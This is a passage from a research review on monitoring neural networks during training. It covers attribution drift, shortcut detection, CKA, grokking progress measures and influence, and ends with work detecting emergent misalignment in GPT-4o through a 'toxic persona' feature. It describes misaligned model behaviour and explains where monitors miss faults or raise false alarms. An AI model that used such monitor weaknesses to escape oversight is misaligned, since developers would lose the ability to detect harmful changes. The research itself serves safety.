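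*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) gives a small example of how monitoring can both miss failures and raise false alarms when the model is fixed and the data change. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and the model returns the first input. In the training data the second input is always 0, so the model is always right. If the second input becomes 1 in every new example, all the answers are wrong, but the attributions stay the same because the model doesn't use that input. If the new data instead consist only of the example (1, 0), the average attribution of the first input rises sharply, but every answer is still right.

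The example also shows that monitoring during training can miss a fault. On probe inputs where the second input is 0, occlusion with a zero baseline gives this faulty model exactly the same scores as a correct one.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for a fixed fraud detector. Over four periods, the share of attribution on the five most important features fell only from 0.18 to 0.17, while the detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Fraud also became rarer, which by itself lowers F1, so the drop in F1 may overstate how much the detector deteriorated.

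### Do implausible explanations point to wrong answers?

An alarm would be easier to interpret if explanations looked different when a model was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They examined 303,768 decisions per network at three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision was whether an X-ray showed one finding, such as an enlarged heart.

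They scored each heat map by its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If 80 per cent of the attribution lies in a chest region that covers half the picture, E is 1.6. E is 1 when the attribution is spread evenly.

The explanations changed between hospitals. For the convolutional network, DenseNet-121, attribution became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. For the vision transformer, attribution became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. But DenseNet-121's average AUC for the same ten findings was higher in Hanoi (0.893) than at the NIH (0.829), perhaps because the Hanoi labels were more accurate. So a shift in attribution away from the chest did not mean that the network had become worse at recognising disease.

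Enrichment also predicted individual errors poorly. Chapagai and colleagues measured how well it separated a network's true positives from its false positives. For DenseNet-121 at the NIH, the AUC was 0.484, slightly worse than chance. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold, had an AUC of 0.646.

The main test was whether enrichment improved an error detector that already used confidence. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the detector on NIH patients and applied it unchanged at all three sites. Their confidence intervals rule out an AUC improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUC by 0.023.

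It did so because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. Among reports of similar confidence, those with more concentrated heat maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi, so the detector rated the better Hanoi reports as more likely to be wrong. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of the reversal comes from the two sites' different mixes of findings, since some findings naturally have more concentrated evidence. Refitting the detector with local labels gave no clear gain for reported findings. It improved the detection of missed findings, by up to 0.052 at Stanford, but that analysis was exploratory.

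Wrong answers can have plausible explanations because confident false alarms come from what looks like strong evidence, which in a chest X-ray is usually in the chest. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), the heat maps of eight confident false alarms for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) looked just like those of 18 correct detections.

However, the same heat maps highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 correct detections. The paper suggests that the network had learned from the hospital's training data to associate the condition with that area. The sample is too small to prove this, but it suggests that explanations may reveal a model's general tendencies even when they can't identify its mistakes.

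Some evidence also suggests that attributions contain information about a model's errors that is missing from its predictions. *EchoMERIT* (2026) describes a corrector for networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate the percentage of the heart's blood pumped out with each beat. Using the attribution maps, the corrector reduced the average error from 5.18 to 4.37 percentage points. The real maps reduced the error 1.68 times as much as shuffled ones, so the location of the attribution mattered. But the corrector learned from labelled examples, and the system's calibration transferred poorly to an outside data set.

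The hospital study examines single predictions of a fixed model, so it does not directly test monitoring during training. A monitor compares a model with an earlier version of itself and averages over many inputs, which could make a weak signal more useful. Still, if more concentrated attribution accompanies errors at one hospital and correct answers at another, engineers who get an alarm can't assume that the change in the heat maps is bad.

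The study also contains a serious failure that no attribution could have revealed. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected less than 1 per cent of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42 per cent at the NIH. It still ranked the X-rays well, with an AUC of 0.83, but the threshold chosen at the NIH was wrong for Stanford. As with T3A, the fault was in the decision rule, but the explainer analysed only the score.

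### Shortcuts that nobody has named

An alarm is most valuable if it can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. In tests such as Dhayalkar's, which used a planted token, the researcher knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the person reading the explanations doesn't know where to look, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

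The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut only if adding the shortcut to other images changed the network's answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. They counted a network as normal only if this happened no more than 10 per cent of the time.

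They then compared heat maps using structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical. These are the results for integrated gradients, with the tag on hand X-rays:

- For a network that relied on the tag, the heat maps of tagged images had a similarity of 0.67 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. Someone who knew about the tag could therefore confirm the shortcut.
- For a normal network, the similarity to the same ideal map was still 0.46. The explainer gave the tag some importance even though the network did not rely on it, which could cause a false alarm.
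- On images without the tag, the maps of the two networks had a similarity of 0.35.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explainers can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects but do not reliably reveal an unknown one. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

They also showed explanations to 200 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog classifier. People who had not heard about possible shortcuts gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heat maps. The heat maps made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. The only group that rejected the classifiers knew about the possible shortcuts and saw explanations that measure how much a prediction depends on a named concept.

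The similarity of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing how much explanations differ between two normal networks. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) found that two clean networks with the same set-up had different explanations, although networks with shortcuts differed more. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the 2022 measures can't identify a useless explainer. In their simulation, the measure for unknown shortcuts was almost the same for ideal heat maps (0.991) as for random ones (0.996).

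Cardozo and colleagues therefore replaced the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier then had to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from. On simple pictures of shapes, it was right for 72 to 83 per cent of heat maps from networks it had not seen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For pictures that belonged to the shortcut's class but lacked the shortcut, it was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time.

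This is encouraging for monitoring, because a probe set will often lack the shortcut. The heat maps contained information that people frequently couldn't see. But the classifier was trained on dozens of networks with the same shortcut it had to detect, so the experiment does not show that it could recognise a new one.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report evidence of a further problem for heat maps. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version had clearly learned to rely on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class.

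The heat maps hardly reflected this. With all five explainers tested, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average attribution in every group of networks. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in that attribution, while its role during training, as a shortcut or as noise, explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that bright, sharply outlined parts of a picture attract attribution mostly regardless of what the network has learned.

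A monitor partly avoids this problem because it uses the same pictures at every checkpoint, so the watermark's brightness stays constant. But the remaining difference in attribution is small and can be in the wrong direction. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark more attribution than networks that relied on it. If contaminated data entered a training run halfway through, attribution to the watermark could therefore fall as the network learned the shortcut. Clark and colleagues compared separate networks of one convolutional design, so it is unknown whether this would happen within a single run.

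Under favourable conditions, other recent methods can find some shortcuts that nobody has described in advance. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that receive both an image and a text. Its method measures the shares of a decision that come from the image and from the text, and flags inputs whose shares are unusual compared with a reference set. A marker planted in pictures of digits raised the image's average share from 40 to 75 per cent, and the method separated shortcut cases from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.987. But the test groups had at most 15 inputs each, and a shortcut already common in the reference set would not look unusual.

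Other methods draw on more than a single input image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups a data set's heat maps by recurring pattern and finds that some groups contain a large proportion of the model's errors, so people can examine those groups first. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction to regions of particular training images and reports finding patch shortcuts that ordinary attributions missed.

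*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) examines patterns of internal activation instead. It calculates how each pattern would change if a training step corrected the model's mistakes. A pattern is suspect if correcting missed positives strengthens it and correcting false positives weakens it. The method needs no labels for the shortcut, but it needs examples the model gets wrong. All these methods analyse finished models, and none has a measured lead time.

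### What an alarm justifies

Explanation drift is a reason to look at a model more closely. Taly and Sato describe an alarm at Google in October 2019, when one input to a content recommendation model suddenly lost importance. An infrastructure migration had left the input missing from many examples, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. After an engineer retrained the model, two other inputs gained importance and the loss of quality disappeared. The explanations changed once because of the fault and again because of the repair, so a monitor that treated every change as harmful would have flagged the repair as well as the fault.

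In *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (2024), Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues at Meta used attributions after another signal had shown that a model's predictions no longer matched what users did. They listed the 30 inputs whose importance had changed most. In all eleven test cases, ten of them simulated, the list included at least one corrupted input. A simpler method based on correlations identified a corrupted input in five of the ten cases where they tried it. Human experts still checked the list for false positives. At both companies the original fault was in the data, not the weights, but attributions could also narrow the search in training, with people confirming the cause.

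Automatic intervention would be harder to justify, especially if harmful changes are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 training runs go wrong, and an alarm goes off in both of them and in 10 healthy runs. Stopping training at every alarm would then interrupt five healthy runs for each faulty one.

Someone who investigates an alarm has to distinguish at least the following causes.

| Possible cause | Usually harmful? | How to check |
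|---|---|---|
| The explainer is noisy | No | Explain slightly altered copies of the same inputs |
| The network encodes the same behaviour differently | No | Use an explainer that depends only on the function |
| Credit has moved by chance between correlated inputs | Only if the inputs can separate in use | Change one input at a time and compare the answers |
| The model has learned a better feature or recovered from a fault | No | Test it on new data from several sources |
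| The model has become more confident | If confidence exceeds accuracy | Measure calibration |
| The model has adopted a shortcut | Often | Add, remove or alter the suspected feature |
| An input is missing or the training data are corrupted | Yes | Inspect recent data for gaps and unusual values |
| The model has lost a feature that a small group of inputs needs | Yes | Measure accuracy separately for that group |

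Even when a model is confirmed to use a suspicious feature, that use may not need correcting. Clark and colleagues point out that a model may use a watermark only to subtract it from the picture, which helps it recognize the animal. Their networks trained with evenly distributed watermarks did equally well on pictures without any. Even a true shortcut can be acceptable if it will stay correlated with the right answer wherever people use the model, and judging that requires knowing how the data was produced.

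## Do measurements of the representations themselves give earlier or surer warning?

A monitor can also compare a network's activations directly, which may reveal a change before it affects the outputs that attributions explain. In small networks trained on arithmetic, some internal measurements changed long before accuracy on new examples did. But to use the most informative of these measurements, researchers had to know what mechanism the network was learning. Representations also change when nothing of interest is happening.

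### Comparing representations with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of two sets of representations from 0 to 1. Its linear version compares two checkpoints in four steps:

1. Run the same probe inputs through both checkpoints and record one layer's activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit.
2. Subtract each column's average from that column.
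3. Multiply every row by every other row of the same table. This gives K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, where Kᵢⱼ is large if the first checkpoint represents inputs i and j similarly.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of K and L:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is high if both checkpoints represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. It stays at 1 when two units trade places.

In the earlier network, where one unit's activation grew tenfold, CKA falls. Suppose the two units' activations are independent and both start with a variance of 1. The first unit's variance rises to 100, and the covariance between its old and new activations is 10. For independent units, the formula reduces to

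CKA = (10² + 1²) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²)) ≈ 0.71

The network still computes the same function, so this is a false alarm. In a layer of 100 such units, rescaling one of them this way would lower CKA to 0.20.

CKA can also miss a change that matters. Suppose the second unit of the rescaled network stops responding to x₂ and responds to an independent third input instead:

f(x) = 0.3 × max(0, 10x₁) + 2 × max(0, x₃)

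At (1, 1, 1), gradient×input goes from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 0, 2). But CKA is still 100²/(100² + 1²) = 0.9999, because the first unit's variance is 100 times the second's and dominates the comparison. In these two examples, each measure misses a change that the other detects.

### Forgetting in fine-tuned CLIP models

In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) tested whether CKA can reveal that a model is losing abilities. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with text. It can do zero-shot classification, which means it can sort pictures into categories without any training on that task, by comparing each picture with a short description of every category. Fine-tuning CLIP on one task often damages this ability on others, and validation accuracy on the new task doesn't show the damage.

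The 48 core runs fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images (EuroSAT) or photographs of pets, with four learning rates and three random seeds. Half the runs updated the whole image encoder, and half used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a frozen network. Xia then measured retention, the percentage of CLIP's original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) that remained after fine-tuning. After finalizing the analysis, Xia added 48 held-out runs on textures and traffic signs.

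Every signal compares the fine-tuned model with the original CLIP on about 200 unlabelled images from the new task. The table shows the rank correlation of each signal with final retention. A negative value means runs with more change tended to retain less.

| Signal | Core runs | Held-out runs | Held-out runs, after first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, averaged over 12 layers | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
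| Change in the final image representation | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Relative change in the weights | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.94 |
| Change in attention entropy, with its sign | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Size of the change in attention entropy | −0.84 | −0.73 | −0.94 |

Xia originally expected attention entropy to work as the warning signal. CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches, and in each layer its attention weights determine how much a summary token draws on each patch. Entropy is high when attention is spread over many patches. Attention is related to attribution but not the same, because it shows where a layer takes information from, not how much each patch contributed to the answer.

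Among runs that shared a data set and fine-tuning method, the change in attention entropy had an average absolute correlation of 0.860 with retention of zero-shot accuracy. But the sign differed between these groups, so the correlation over all core runs fell to 0.361. If the sign had to be fixed in advance, the average within groups would be 0.385, compared with 0.787 for CKA. On EuroSAT, for example, full fine-tuning and LoRA, each at its best learning rate, both increased attention entropy by about 1 per cent, but full fine-tuning retained 41.2 per cent of the zero-shot accuracy and LoRA retained 86.4 per cent.

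Xia traced the sign of the entropy change to the last six layers and suggested that it mostly reflects the task. In this account, attention spreads out on satellite images because land use shows in the texture of the whole image, and narrows on pet photos because breed shows in a single object. Xia therefore predicted that attention would broaden on the new texture task and narrow on traffic signs, and it did in 7 of 8 and 8 of 8 configurations, respectively. Xia's earlier *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) reported more favourable results for attention entropy. In its 80 runs, entropy change correlated with zero-shot accuracy at 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on pets, but each correlation was calculated within a single data set.

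CKA predicted retention in the core runs almost as well after the first of six epochs (0.959) as at the end (0.960). The early warning was limited, because the runs' order by CKA hardly changed after the first epoch, and the typical run had already made 40 per cent of its total weight change by then. Zero-shot accuracy on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after the first epoch had a correlation of 0.967 with retention, so the forgetting was probably already visible in the model's answers. CKA's advantage was that it needed no labels or CIFAR-100 images.

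Part of the correlation may also come from the learning rate, which engineers know before training starts. In three of the four groups of core runs, retention fell steadily as the learning rate rose. The samples were too small to distinguish CKA statistically from the change in the final representation or in the weights. But weight change can be misleading. Training only the last layer at a high learning rate changed the weights more than one of the full fine-tuning configurations did, yet retention was 83.8 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for the full fine-tuning.

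A more practical test is whether the signals help to choose between runs that look equally good. Among EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, a random choice would retain 41.2 per cent on average. Choosing by CKA retained 50.1 per cent, by the change in the final representation 56.9, and by the size of the entropy change 24.0. The study covers one family of models and short training runs, and all its findings about the signals are correlations.

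### Grokking and progress measures

Internal measurements should have the clearest advantage when a network develops a new mechanism before using it. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a network generalises late, after it has already memorised its training data. Researchers first described it in 2022 in small networks.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Their transformer added two numbers modulo 113, returning the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of all pairs, and it generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs.

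The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c with waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes mainly five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every wave equals 1 at the correct answer. With equal weights, the five waves add up to 5 there and to about −2 for the next number, so the correct answer wins clearly.

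From this, Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only these five frequencies (and a constant) remain in its outputs, so it falls as the new mechanism becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only these frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Training went through three stages:

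- Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The new mechanism was forming.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution and test loss suddenly dropped.

Excluded loss therefore began to change about 8,000 epochs before test performance did. Attributions would probably have shown less, since both solutions use the same two numbers. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to track only because they had reverse-engineered the trained network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures cannot predict when test performance will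 jump.

### Signals that don't require the finished mechanism

More recent studies have tried to detect grokking with general properties of a network. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how well the second-to-last layer separates the possible answers, which are the classes:

ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their class centre)

If the centres are 4 apart and the examples lie 2 from their own centre, the ratio is 4²/2² = 4. If the examples move to within 1 of their centre, it rises to 16. The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, it went off 500 to 1,300 steps before validation accuracy passed 95 per cent, and 950 steps before on average. An alarm based on the size of the weights came 450 steps too late on average.

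The choice of 95 per cent probably accounts for part of that lead. In a separate set of five runs, validation accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was already between 7 and 99 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. An alarm set at, say, 10 per cent validation accuracy might have come almost as early, using the same labelled examples that ILDR needs. The lead varied with the amount of training data. It was 3,400 steps when the network trained on 20 per cent of all pairs, but at 40 per cent the alarm came 500 steps late, and at 50 per cent the lead was zero. Golwala did not test how often the alarm goes off in networks that would never generalise.

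Other measures may work without held-out data. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that several measures of representations follow nearly the same curve on training and test data, even while training and test accuracy diverge.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses gradients instead of representations. The method takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeats the steps in the opposite order from the same starting weights, and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. A large difference indicates that the loss is strongly curved. In networks that learned to translate commands into actions or to track how deeply brackets were nested, this difference rose 200 to 112,000 steps before generalisation, although one network generalised without any alarm.

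These long leads do little to predict when generalisation will happen. In the bracket task at one learning rate, the alarm came at step 200 in all three runs, while generalisation came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu reports that the lead grows more than proportionally with the time to generalisation, but an alarm that always went off at step 200 would produce the same pattern. If the time to generalisation doubled from 400 to 800 steps, that alarm's lead would triple from 200 to 600.

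Xu also reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means that none of the controls generalised, not that the alarm did not trigger in them. The alarm requires only a tenfold rise in the measure and a minimum absolute value. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, the same measure rose 30- to 50-fold in controls that did not generalise.

*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) shows how much such a lead can depend on knowing the task. Sivasankar tracked how many hidden units had the same dominant frequency in their responses to the different answers. That frequency depends on the order in which the answers are listed, and multiplication requires a special order. Modulo 7, for example, the answers can be listed as successive powers of 3, which are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two numbers then amounts to adding their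 positions, counted from zero, so regular waves can encode the task.

Sivasankar trained 60 networks on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113 and analysed the same activations in different orders. In all 60, the signal crossed its threshold earliest when the activations were in the right order. The table shows how many steps before grokking, on average, the signal first crossed the threshold.

| Modulus | Right order | Usual order |
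|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,850 | −105 |
| 97 | 1,745 | −789 |
| 113 | 890 | −1,511 |

With the usual order, the average alarm came too late for every modulus. Even with the right order, the timing of the signal correlated only weakly with the timing of grokking (0.18 across all the tasks tested). Memorisation of the training set also came before grokking in all 179 networks that grokked, and by a wider average margin than the signal did. Anything that happens early in training will have a long lead, so a lead alone doesn't show that a signal has detected the new mechanism. Sivasankar withdrew the claims in an earlier version that the signal caused and predicted grokking.

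*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) makes the comparison that Xu's controls leave open. Its activation-based signal crossed the threshold in all 15 networks that generalised and in none of 15 controls, with a typical lead of 84 epochs. But the result did not hold in networks with ReLU units. When the researchers varied the network's size and the modulus, the time at which the signal crossed the threshold no longer indicated whether a network would generalise. They concluded that the signal shows only that the network has begun to learn features.

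All these networks are small and solve artificial tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports the concern that results from such simplified settings may not carry over to realistic ones. It also notes that in large-scale training, test performance usually follows training performance closely, so a mechanism would affect accuracy much sooner after it forms.

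### Movement after accuracy has settled

Internal measurements can also keep changing after behaviour has stopped changing. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions a network uses to represent the input numbers. In one configuration, the rank fell from about 48 when the network generalised to about 12 after much longer training. The decline continued for at least 10,000 steps after generalisation, so monitoring the rank would have shown a large internal change while accuracy was already high.

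How much of the decline came after the model generalised depended on the architecture. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, to an otherwise identical transformer reduced the share of the decline that was complete at generalisation from 87 to 25 per cent. A noise floor measured on one architecture may therefore be wrong for another.

Random variation in the gradients can also move a representation while the loss stays level on average. Take a network with one hidden unit whose output is u × v × x, trained to output 3x on data with random errors in the labels. The weights (3, 1) and (√3, √3) compute the same function. If the output at one step is too high by e and the learning rate is η, gradient descent on the squared error replaces u by u − ηevx and v by v − ηeux. Squaring both and subtracting gives

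new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) × (1 − η²e²x²)

Positive and negative errors largely cancel in their effect on the product uv, which stays near 3. But e² is positive whatever the sign of the error, so for small steps the difference between u² and v² keeps shrinking. With η = 0.01, x = 1 and errors of typical size 1, the difference halves about every 7,000 steps. The hidden activation drifts from 3 towards 1.73 while the output stays near 3. In a layer where several units drift by different factors, CKA would fall even though the function had hardly changed.

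Such movement doesn't require noise. Nanda and colleagues trained on the whole training set at every step, so there was no variation between batches. The total size of their network's weights still fell while the training and test losses were flat, likely because of weight decay.

### Influence between training examples

Another way to look for internal change is to measure how much training on one example helps the network with another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates this influence by sampling many slightly altered versions of a checkpoint's weights and measuring how closely the losses on two examples rise and fall together across those versions. If the losses move together, giving more weight to one example in training should also reduce the loss on the other.

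The theory predicts a peak when a network is between two solutions. Let p be the probability that a sampled version uses the first solution. If the two solutions differ by d₁ in their loss on one example and by d₂ on the other, the switch between them contributes

p × (1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

to the covariance of the losses. If both differences are 2, this is 1 when the solutions are equally likely, but only 0.36 when p is 0.9. The peak is also highest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, which helps to identify what the network is learning.

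Lee and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first, a dog example helped the network learn about a sparrow, because both are animals. The example began to hinder that learning once the network started to separate mammals from birds, and its influence peaked as the network learned each new distinction. Retraining the network without the dog example gave a similar pattern.

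Induction is the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In Pythia language models, the influence between tokens in such patterns began to strengthen around training step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. This timing agrees with separate findings about when the models build the mechanism for induction. The influence between opening and closing brackets and similar marks changed sign early in training.

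Influence can show that a transition is happening and which data drive it. The theory predicts that influence peaks during the transition, not before it, so the peak may come no earlier than the change in behaviour. Influence could start rising sooner, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether that rise could serve as a warning. They found that giving more weight to induction patterns sped up the mechanism's development more when done just as the mechanism began to form than when done earlier. This suggests that influence could help engineers time an intervention.

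Their theory also uses the local learning coefficient, which describes how much a network's weights can change without noticeably increasing its loss. The coefficient is λ if the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. For a single weight w with loss w², an increase of 0.0001 in the loss lets w move 0.01 in either direction, and λ is ½. With loss w⁴, the same increase lets w move 0.1 in either direction, and λ is ¼. A lower coefficient means that more weight settings work almost equally well, and in this theory such a solution counts as simpler.

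A change in this coefficient at constant loss could show that training has moved to a solution of different complexity. Rescaling a hidden unit without changing the function causes a false alarm with CKA, but in theory it would not with this coefficient, because the exponent λ stays the same. But researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling nearby weights, and the estimate may still depend on the scale. Lee and colleagues use the coefficient to explain why transitions occur, but they track influence in their experiments.

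### How do these measurements compare with attributions?

The measurements differ in what they can detect, what someone has to know beforehand and how much computation they add.

| Measurement | What it can detect | Needed in advance | Computation per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input, integrated gradients | Changes in the function, and which input parts are involved | Probe inputs, and a baseline for integrated gradients | 1 to 300 gradient evaluations per input |
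| CKA | Changes in how inputs relate to each other inside the network | Probe inputs and a reference checkpoint | 1 run per input |
| ILDR | Better separation of classes | Labelled held-out examples | 1 run per example |
| Progress measures | Formation of one particular mechanism | The mechanism | 1 run per input |
| Xu's batch-order test | Changes in the curvature of the loss | Training batches | 20 gradient evaluations on batches |
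| Influence | Which examples help or harm others | Examples or groups to compare | Many sampled versions of the weights |

For 200 probe inputs, CKA requires 200 runs of the network, while integrated gradients requires 4,000 to 60,000 gradient evaluations. Even a measurement that needs little computation can noticeably lengthen training when the network is small. In Golwala's tests, computing ILDR took 25 to 41 times as long as a training step, so measuring it every 100 steps added 25 to 41 per cent to the training time.

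Internal measurements can reveal changes that no implementation-invariant explainer detects, but a fall in CKA doesn't show what has changed. Attributions identify which parts of the input gained or lost importance. Using both would help engineers interpret an alarm. If CKA falls and the attributions stay the same, likely explanations include a harmless re-encoding and a mechanism that doesn't yet affect the output. If the attributions shift while CKA stays near 1, the change may be in a low-variance unit or in how later layers use the representation.

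None of these studies computed CKA and input attributions on the same training runs. Xia's comparison is the closest, but it used attention and looked at the loss of an old ability instead of the adoption of a shortcut. To compare the two measures fairly, researchers would have to set both alarms to the same false-alarm rate in ordinary runs, then measure how long before the same change in behaviour each one goes off.

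## What has been learned from tracking explanations while training large language models?

Researchers who monitor large language models during training mostly track internal features and directions that represent a concept or a character trait, and rarely use token attributions. These features and directions can distinguish well-behaved from misbehaving models quite reliably, but where researchers have compared when they changed with when behaviour changed, the two mostly changed together.

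### What replaces token attributions?

Explaining a language model's answer takes more computation than explaining a classifier's single output, because the answer runs to hundreds of tokens and each token has its own attribution over all the text before it. Explaining 100 answers of 300 tokens each with integrated gradients would take 600,000 to 9 million gradient evaluations per checkpoint. The answers also change between checkpoints, so researchers can explain the same output each time only if they choose it in advance, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* does with fixed token pairs.

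Token attributions are also poorly suited to detecting some worrying changes. If a user who needs money quickly asks for ideas, a normal model might suggest freelance work, while a misaligned one might suggest robbing a bank. Both answers may depend equally on the words "money" and "quick". They differ because of the character the model adopts, which no word in the prompt represents.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. It approximates the activation vector h at each token as a sum of learned directions dᵢ:

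h ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector and zᵢ is the activation of feature i, which a small network computes from h. Training makes the approximation as accurate as possible while allowing only a few zᵢ to be nonzero at any token. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most to find out what it represents.

Researchers who know in advance which trait they are looking for can build a direction for it without an SAE. They prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, record the average activations h̄⁺ and h̄⁻, and subtract:

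v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

A checkpoint's movement along the trait direction v is the dot product of v and the change in the checkpoint's average activation, divided by the length of v. For example, if h̄⁺ is (4, 1) and h̄⁻ is (1, 1), then v is (3, 0). Suppose training moves the average activation on some neutral prompts from (2, 3) to (2.6, 5). The total movement is about 2.1, but the movement along the trait direction is only 0.6.

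Like CKA, both methods can raise false alarms over a harmless re-encoding. A feature can also be active without influencing the answer. Researchers test its influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations as the model generates text and checking whether the behaviour changes.

### A feature that rises with bad training data

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using insecure code and bad advice on eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples in each training set. Their misalignment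 score is the share of answers to 44 unrelated questions that a grading model rates as malicious.

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active at each token, on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then narrowed the features down in three steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose across nine misaligned models.
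2. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 features.
3. Keep the ten that most strongly cause misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features ranks tenth, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. It activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Steering towards it made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also separated all the aligned models in the comparison from all the misaligned ones, although the comparison included the nine models used to determine the feature's rank.

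To test whether the feature could give early warning, Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad data. The misalignment score stayed at zero until bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code. The toxic persona feature rose substantially with only 5 per cent bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

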